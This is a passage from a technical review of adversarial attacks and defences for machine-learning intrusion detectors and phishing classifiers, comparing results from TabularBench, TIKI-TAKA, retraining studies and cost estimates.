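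The phishing task has only 14 constraints and 63 features, which describe web addresses. Half of the addresses are malicious. The false-alarm rates in this table are again calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Design | Recall under CAA, ordinary training | Recall under CAA, adversarial training | Legitimate addresses flagged, ordinary training | Legitimate addresses flagged, adversarial training |
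|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 6% | 8% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 6% | 9% |
| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 7% | 8% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 9% | 22% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 5% | 59% |

TabTransformer was joint best on the botnet task with ordinary training but worst here, so a design that does well on one task may do badly on another. STG did best on both. Its gates may have removed features that an attacker could exploit, which would fit the earlier findings on feature selection, but they could also have removed useful ones.

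Adversarial training improved all five designs, by 20 to 81 points, but the two best results also came with the most false alarms. TabNet flagged 59% of legitimate addresses, which makes its 91.8% almost meaningless, and STG's false alarms more than doubled. VIME's 69.8% is arguably the most useful result in the table. A firm ranking would require adjusting each cut-off until all five models flagged the same share of legitimate addresses, then repeating the attack.

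The protection also depends on the attack budget. With a budget ten times as large, recall dropped to 0% for the adversarially trained TabNet but stayed above 40% for the best TabNet also trained with synthetic data.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested every model with an attack that ignored the constraints. On the botnet task, this attack never succeeded against any of the five designs after ordinary training, so TabNet appeared as robust as TabTransformer. On phishing, RLN kept 90.1% recall and TabTransformer 82.5%, well ahead of STG's 59.6%, but RLN and TabTransformer did worst when the attack respected the constraints. After adversarial training, the two attacks' results on phishing were within three points of each other.

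### TIKI-TAKA's three defences

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras presented their framework in the workshop paper *Tiki-Taka* (2020). A later version, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (2022), adds a test on a second dataset. The detectors are a plain network with three hidden layers, a convolutional network (CNN), and C-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. All three take 65 features as input from the original, faulty version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

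Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. In each, the attacker sends a flow, learns only whether the system accepted it, and tries again with a slightly different version. The attacks could change 22 features, mostly measures of the time between packets, by at most 20% each, and had to keep each mean consistent with its minimum and maximum.

These rules are stricter than those in most studies, but they still allow some impossible flows. An attack could change the gaps between the client's packets without changing the flow's packet rate. It could also change the timing of the server's replies, which an intruder can influence only indirectly.

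The three defences work as follows:

- In the vote, a flow passes only if all three models label it benign.
- For ensemble adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues attacked all three trained models with FGSM and two iterative versions of it. They then retrained each model on the original data plus the combined 3.5 million adversarial examples.
- Query detection stores the last 500 flows from each address. A small network reduces each flow to three numbers, and the system blocks the address if a new flow is too close, on average, to its 200 nearest neighbours in the store.

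The table gives the average attack success rate over the five attacks. Rows without voting also average over the three models. In the two-class task, the detectors only separate benign from malicious traffic, while in the other task they also identify 14 types of intrusion.

| Defence | Two classes | 15 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| Voting | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial training | 18.9% | 14.5% |
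| Voting and adversarial training | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Adversarial training and query detection | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| All three | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Voting beat adversarial training in both tasks, clearly in the first and narrowly in the second. The attacks targeted the vote itself, so this result addresses the objection by He and colleagues to ensembles whose designers attack only one member. The answer is only partial because an attacker with access to the three models could use their gradients.

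Precision dropped only from about 97% to 96% when all the models had to agree before traffic was labelled benign. This rule could have caused many more false alarms, but the models presumably agreed on most benign traffic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training, because the training examples came from white-box attacks that could change any feature, whereas the tests used different attacks on 22 features. The paper's text also gives 5.78% as the attack success rate after adversarial training in the two-class task, but its figures show that 5.78% is the average reduction in that rate. The rate was still about 17% with the voting system included in the average.

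Testing the retrained network only on old attacks would have overstated the benefit of adversarial training. Only 40% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the plain network still fooled it after retraining. But when Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on the retrained network, the success rate was 22.9%, about two thirds of the 33.8% before retraining.

### Why voting stopped some intrusions and not others

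This table gives attack success rates by type of traffic, which show where the vote's advantage came from. It covers the two-class task under the Pointwise attack, which adds noise until the flow passes and then undoes as many of the changes as it can.

| Traffic | Plain network | CNN | C-LSTM | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 40.2% | 0.7% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Slow denial of service (SlowHTTPTest) | 99.0% | 0.0% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
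| FTP password guessing | 68.1% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 0.0% |
| HOIC flood | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Infiltration | 56.1% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |

In the first four rows, at least one model was almost impossible to fool, and one alarm was enough to stop the flow. In the last two rows, all the models failed at the same rate, probably on the same flows, and the vote didn't help. A defender could check for this overlap before building an ensemble by comparing which flows each model misses under attack.

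Faulty data may partly explain two of the vote's successes. The models confused SlowHTTPTest with FTP password guessing about half the time, which suggests that these are the two classes with the recording error that *NetSentry* found.

### What query detection adds

Query detection has the best results in the comparison, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on top of adversarial training. It triggered between the 201st and 208th query, almost as soon as it had stored enough flows to compare. The attacks needed more queries than that on average, from 357 for Pointwise to about 95,000 for the slowest.

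Four of the five attacks still succeeded about 6% of the time, mostly on infiltration traffic and mostly with the first query. The detector was already missing those flows, so no defence against tampering could have stopped them. Zhang and colleagues traced these misses to features they had removed because the attack might affect them. Restoring one, the total time between packets from the server, raised detection of infiltration to over 97%.

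An attacker who knows about the query detector could get around it by spreading the queries over several addresses, which is easy for somebody who controls a botnet, or by sending filler. The system needs 200 similar flows among the last 500, so roughly three unrelated flows for every two queries should keep an address below the limit. Zhang and colleagues mention filler as a reason for the large store but did not test it. An attacker could also build the examples on a substitute model, which requires no queries. Query detection may well be worth having, but its low figures come from tests in which the attacker did nothing to hide the search.

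On the second dataset, CIC-IDS2017, adversarial training and query detection together stopped every attack on all types of traffic except infiltration, where four of the five attacks succeeded on a third of the flows. Zhang and colleagues think the defences did better there because the traffic is less varied.

### Neural networks and a random forest

In June 2026, Raj and colleagues compared an undefended CNN, LSTM (a recurrent network) and random forest on ACI-IoT-2023. The random forest was the most accurate on clean data, at 99.98%. Under attack at ε = 0.01, its accuracy fell to about 27%, while the CNN kept 95.5% and the LSTM fell in between. The researchers recommend CNNs for networks that expect adversarial attacks.

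A forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples built on the CNN. These examples barely affected the CNN but severely degraded the forest's performance, even though transferred examples are usually weaker than a direct attack.

Their explanation is that a tree splits the data at exact thresholds, which a small change can cross, whereas a neural network's output changes smoothly. That may be right, but the choice of features probably made the trees much more vulnerable. The models' inputs included each flow's ID, timestamp and port numbers, and the attack could alter all of them. If the destination ports have a standard deviation of 20,000, an ε of 0.01 lets the attack change port 80 to port 280, which an intruder attacking a web server can't do. That change could send a flow down a different branch of every tree that uses the port.

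The forest's accuracy of 27% is almost exactly the share of benign traffic in the dataset, so it may have labelled nearly everything benign once the attack disturbed a few identifiers it relied on. Retraining the models without those identifiers would show whether the forest is really so fragile.

Other tests have found the opposite. In *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection*, the random forest was more robust than the neural models. Which model family does better seems to depend on the features and the attack, so neither result supports a general rule.

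The type of intrusion also mattered a great deal. Raj and colleagues report that F1 scores for reconnaissance, such as scans for vulnerable machines, fell by up to 78%, compared with 0.04% for password guessing. An average over all traffic hides such differences, and would have hidden the vote's failure on HOIC floods.

### Do the gains add up?

TabularBench and TIKI-TAKA both report the four results needed for this comparison: neither defence, the architectural change alone, adversarial training alone, and both together. In TIKI-TAKA's two-class task, voting, the architectural change, left 41% of the original evasions when used alone, and adversarial training alone left 70%. If the two worked independently, their effects would multiply, leaving 29% of the original evasions and an attack success rate of 7.7%. The actual rate was 12.0%, slightly worse than with voting alone.

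The table makes the same calculation for five cases. It gives the share of malicious inputs that got through under attack.

| Case | Neither | Architecture alone | Adversarial training alone | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer replaced by STG | 91.1% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer replaced by VIME | 91.1% | 50.5% | 43.3% | 30.2% | 24.0% |
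| Botnet, VIME replaced by STG | 59.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| TIKI-TAKA, voting, two classes | 26.9% | 11.0% | 18.9% | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| TIKI-TAKA, voting, 15 classes | 22.5% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 10.6% | 8.6% |

Combining the two changes worked better than either alone in three of the five cases, but only in the first was the gain larger than expected if their effects were independent. That is also the case where false alarms rose to 22%, so part of the gain probably comes from flagging more traffic of every kind. In the botnet case, either change alone removed nearly all the evasions, and the networks missed the remaining rows even without an attack, so combining the changes had no further benefit.

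TIKI-TAKA's results suggest that adversarial training can reduce the advantage of voting over a single model. Before retraining, the vote's attack success rate in the two-class task was nearly nine percentage points lower than that of the CNN, the most robust single model. Afterwards it was about two points lower. All three models had learned from the same pool of adversarial examples, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Giving each model a different set of examples might preserve more of the vote's advantage but protect each model somewhat less.

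## What do the defences cost on a working network?

A defence can add computing time when the detector is trained, when it classifies each flow, and when changes in traffic force the operator to update it. Adversarial training adds most of its computing time during training, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. Ensembles, filters and randomised smoothing add computation for every flow. A smaller network may save time in both training and classification. A defence that raises more false alarms also takes up analysts' time, which can easily cost more than the computing.

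| Defence | Before deployment | On every flow | When traffic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Roughly 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training | Nothing extra | Generate new examples and train again |
| Smaller network, fewer features | Less than for a large network | Less than for a large network | Retrain, and check that the chosen features still work |
| Several models | One training run per model | One run per model | Retrain every model |
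| Filter or cleaner | Train the extra component | Run the extra component as well as the detector | Retrain both and reset the threshold |
| Randomised smoothing | Train on noisy copies | 100 runs per prediction and 10,000 per certificate, in the MARS experiments | Retrain, and possibly choose the noise again |

The time adversarial training takes depends heavily on how realistic the examples are. At the speeds in the experiments described earlier, making one altered copy of each of 50,000 flows would take 1.7 hours with PGD, 8 hours with PANTS and 13 hours with FENCE. Any of these would fit into a day, but for a million flows FENCE would take 11 days. These estimates assume one machine like those in the studies, which used different hardware. They also assume one copy per flow, whereas full adversarial training makes new copies on every pass through the data.

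### Speed on live traffic

In Olukola and Rahimi's tests, their six-model system, AMDS, processed 6,172 flows per second on a server with a graphics card, or 0.16 milliseconds per flow. Turning on its shortcut for confident votes slowed it to 4,989 flows per second, even though about 76% of flows took the shortcut.

The shortcut probably failed to save time because all six models still ran on every flow and the main calculation it skipped was small. That calculation, a flow's distance from typical benign traffic, takes about 6,000 multiplications with 77 features, fewer than the small neural network alone needs. Olukola and Rahimi don't give the speed of the plain vote or of a single model, so their figures don't show how much time the defence adds.

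Whether 6,172 flows per second is enough depends on the traffic. The example flow from the first section contains 1,560 packets of 440 bytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link full of such flows carries about 1,800 of them per second, which AMDS could handle. But a flood of the smallest Ethernet packets, each with a new source port, uses only 1% of the link and creates about 149,000 flows per second, 24 times what AMDS can process. An intruder could start such a flood to overload the detector, so an operator should test a defence at the highest flow rate the network might carry.

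The measurement also used stored flow records, so it leaves out the work of capturing packets and computing features. The 0.16 milliseconds is one second divided by 6,172, which doesn't show how long an individual flow would wait for its result. That delay hardly matters for a detector that waits for complete flows, because the example flow takes 12 seconds to finish. It matters much more for a system that inspects each packet before letting it through.

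Smoothing needs far more computing power. BARS certified about 50 of Kitsune's packets per second, while the full link carries 2.8 million 440-byte packets per second. Certifying them all would take tens of thousands of graphics cards. If a flow took as long to certify as a packet, the link's 1,800 flows per second would need about 36 cards. An operator might reasonably certify only a sample.

Some defences also need a lot of memory. TIKI-TAKA's query detector keeps the last 500 flows from each address. If it stores each flow as three 32-bit numbers, it needs 6 kilobytes per address, or 6 gigabytes for a million addresses. Storing all 65 original features instead would take 130 gigabytes. An attacker who can forge source addresses could fill that memory.

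elShehaby and Matrawy claim that their small network has no overhead at all. They report training times but no time per flow. It almost certainly runs faster than the deep networks, though perhaps not by much. Their largest network has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only about four times as long to train. Fixed costs, such as moving data, probably account for much of the time in small networks. Using fewer features could save more, if the extraction program can skip computing the rest. A 2025 version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has over 300 features, so there may be plenty to skip.

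### When ordinary traffic changes

elShehaby and Matrawy also call adversarial training reactive, because its protection is often tied to the attack used in training. This suggests that architectural defences should need less retraining. It is true of a vote or a shallow network when only the attack algorithm changes, since neither learns from adversarial examples. It isn't true of a filter trained to recognise particular attacks, which may need new examples just as often.

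Changes in ordinary traffic, known as concept drift, affect every kind of defence. Suppose a company adopts video calls, and its average packet rate rises from 100 to 150 packets per second. A benign flow with average features used to have a logit of −0.5 on the three-feature detector. Its packet rate is now one standard deviation above the old average, so its logit rises to 1.5 and it causes a false alarm. The operator could remove the false alarm by recomputing the averages used to standardise the features. But the example flood, at 130 packets per second, would then have a below-average rate and a logit of −0.9, so the detector would miss it. The detector therefore needs new weights, whichever defence is in use.

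The defences also go out of date. MANDA compares each flow with clusters of older traffic, AMDS measures distance from what used to be typical, and a cleaner rebuilds flows using patterns that may no longer hold. A threshold that once flagged 5% of clean flows might now flag 20%. A formally verified detector needs a new proof after every retraining, because the old proof applies only to the old weights.

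Feature selection is partly an exception. The perturb-ability score depends mostly on what an intruder can control, which doesn't change when employees start making video calls. Its components for correlation and number of distinct values do depend on the data, as does the F-test ranking that elShehaby and Matrawy used to choose 30 features. Changing the set of inputs usually requires training a new network, although a network with one hidden layer trains in seconds.

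Experiments rarely cover drift and evasion together. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which concerns Android malware, observes that most adversarial tests assume the data stays the same, while research on drift has developed largely separately. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) studies network traffic, with an attacker who has no access to the detector and doesn't know that drift has weakened it. The attacker adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets and recomputes the checksums to keep them valid. Such changes could lower the detection rate on drifted traffic, but some raised it.

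Blind padding could backfire. Padding the example flow's packets by an average of 50 bytes raises their mean size by 0.17 standard deviations. The three-feature detector has a weight of −1 on packet size, so the logit falls from 1.1 to 0.93, which isn't enough to evade detection. If retraining had changed that weight to +1, the same padding would make the flow look more suspicious.

### Does daily retraining stop attacks by itself?

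If an attacker needs time to prepare, the detector may have changed by the time the attack begins. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which elShehaby and Matrawy revised in March 2026, tests this on the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of the current and previous days' traffic, without adversarial examples. They then attacked each detector using gradients that were current, one day old or two days old. The table gives the share of malicious flows that evaded detection under PGD, compared with none before the attack.

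| Detector | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks using old gradients were clearly less effective, but one flow in seven still got past the plain network after two days. The convolutional network's main problem was false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that PGD made it flag about 75% of benign flows, and that this share fell to 11% after a day. These false alarms matter less than the evasions because the attack altered the entire test set, including benign flows, and an intruder usually can't alter other people's traffic.

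The support vector machine's recovery is suspiciously complete, with accuracy returning to exactly its pre-attack level under all three attacks on both days. An old attack would have no effect on a linear detector only if its changes to the features almost cancelled out under the new weights. That would be surprising, because the old and new detectors were trained on overlapping data and both classify nearly every clean flow correctly. It is also hard to reconcile with how well adversarial examples transferred between models trained on separate parts of NSL-KDD.

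The dataset may exaggerate the effect, because its creators ran different kinds of intrusion on different days. A day's retraining could therefore change the detector much more than it would on a working network. The study also doesn't state the perturbation budget. Still, an operator who already retrains to keep up with drift gets whatever protection this offers without extra work. But retraining doesn't make the new detector harder to attack with gradients taken from that detector, and attackers can retrain their own substitute models. Blind padding uses no gradients, so elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on it.

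### Learning from attacks as they arrive

Adaptive continuous adversarial training (ACAT) adds adversarial examples to this routine. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy, 2024) tested it on a spam filter. A separate network examines messages offline and collects those that look adversarial, and the filter learns from them at its next retraining.

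Moving the separate network offline cut the time to classify 10,000 messages from 41.7 seconds to 12.6 seconds, because that network no longer had to check each message before a decision. But an adversarial message can get through until the next retraining.

Retraining on new examples can make a network forget older ones. ACAT counters this with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

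(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value before retraining, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was for the older data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights therefore change less.

After three retraining sessions with the penalty, accuracy on the altered test messages rose from 69.7% to 88.0%. Fine-tuning without the penalty did better, reaching 96.4%, although its accuracy on the original training messages dropped from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%. The paper calls the difference insignificant because the two methods' confidence intervals mostly overlap. But its own standard deviations over five runs give intervals of about 94.8% to 97.9% for fine-tuning and 86.5% to 89.5% with the penalty, which don't overlap. Fine-tuning seems to have been the better choice unless losing accuracy on the original messages is very harmful.

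The researchers published a version for intrusion detectors in 2025. In *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, Matrawy (2025) describes its results as feature-space results. The spam figures are poor evidence of how it performs on network traffic, because replacing words with synonyms has little in common with delaying packets.

Labelling is also harder with network traffic. The separate network wrongly flagged 7% of normal messages in a small, balanced test. As with the earlier filters, that rate would make nearly all the flags wrong on a network where adversarial flows are rare. If the system labelled every flagged flow as malicious, it would learn almost entirely from mislabelled normal traffic. Somebody would have to check the flags, which would be expensive.

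Frequent retraining also exposes the detector to attacks through its training data. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024) considers attackers who plant samples containing a hidden pattern in that data. The samples are correctly labelled, so they are hard to spot, and the detector learns to associate the pattern with benign traffic. The attacker later adds the pattern to malicious traffic to evade detection.

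Niknami and Wu (2026), in *AdaptiveOnline-IDS*, use distillation to shrink the detector and continual learning to train it on new kinds of intrusion one after another. They also examine whether the order of these tasks matters, which is sensible because an operator can't choose the order in which new intrusions appear. They aim to keep up with new intrusions, which is a different problem from resisting adversarial examples.

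### Are these attacks practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that many defences may be unnecessarily expensive because the attacks they counter are unrealistic. An intruder can't reach the feature row and so faces all the difficulties of problem-space attacks, normally without knowing which features the detector uses or seeing its output. Somebody with enough access to read that output could find a working change by trial and error, without any gradients.

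Matrawy gives examples of gradient attacks that make unworkable changes to network traffic. One changed the address 172.31.66.5 to 172.31.66.0, which usually identifies a whole network rather than a machine. Another moved traffic from port 443, which secure websites use, to port 442, which a firewall would probably block. These are good objections to attacks that ignore domain constraints, but they don't apply to attacks that leave addresses and ports unchanged.

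Researchers who design attacks share some of these doubts. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) also calls feature-space attacks impractical, and makes the case for attacks that alter the traffic itself without full knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy's review identifies three routes that don't require the model's internals, and finds a problem with each:

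- Blind padding needs no knowledge at all, but its effect is unpredictable.
- Silent probing, as in the 2025 black-box study by Ennaji and colleagues, relies on signals that vary with network load. Some of them, such as the detector's processor use, would also be hard for an outsider to observe.
- A botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues trains a substitute model on captured traffic, then delays, adds or enlarges packets. It assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

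The transfer experiments on NSL-KDD weaken the last objection, because each model was trained on separate data. An attacker may therefore need only similar data, although two random parts of one dataset are much more alike than traffic from two companies. PANTS also shows that software can find valid packet sequences that fool a classifier, at least when the attacker has the classifier or a good copy of it.

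Whether a detector gives attackers feedback depends on how the operator uses it. A system that only alerts analysts reveals little, but if it automatically blocks suspicious flows, the sender can see which ones were rejected because those connections fail. The attacks on TIKI-TAKA needed only this feedback. Operators who turn on automatic blocking therefore have more reason to use query detection or adversarial training.

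An intruder who controls an infected machine can often change its traffic without editing individual packets, by changing the settings of the program that sends them, such as how often the program contacts its controller. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines "host-space" perturbations as a separate category.

In the position paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simpler methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. The phishing pages that NIST describes fit this view. However, defenders could easily miss such attacks, because a successful evasion raises no alarm and padded packets look much like ordinary ones. The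 evidence that simple methods work is therefore stronger than the evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

Automation could make sophisticated methods easier to use. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacking agent and a defending agent that both improve over time. This models a long contest more realistically than a single attack on a fixed detector does, but it isn't evidence that intruders already use such agents.

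### When the cost is worth paying

A defence that adds no overhead in operation can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare. The clearest case is removing features that an intruder can easily change, provided that detection stays as good. Adversarial training is also fairly easy to justify for an operator who already retrains regularly, but only if it improves robustness. It did not do so when Olukola and Rahimi retrained their six models on PGD examples, as average accuracy under attack went from 80.9% to 80.3%.

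For many defences, false alarms will matter more than hardware. Suppose a network carries a million benign flows a day and a defence raises the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, producing 1,000 extra alarms a day. If an analyst paid $50 an hour spends five minutes on each, the extra alarms take 83 hours a day and cost about $1.5 million a year. If the defence prevents one successful intrusion a year, it pays for itself only when that intrusion would have cost more than $1.5 million. With an increase of 0.001 percentage points, the break-even figure drops to about $15,000.
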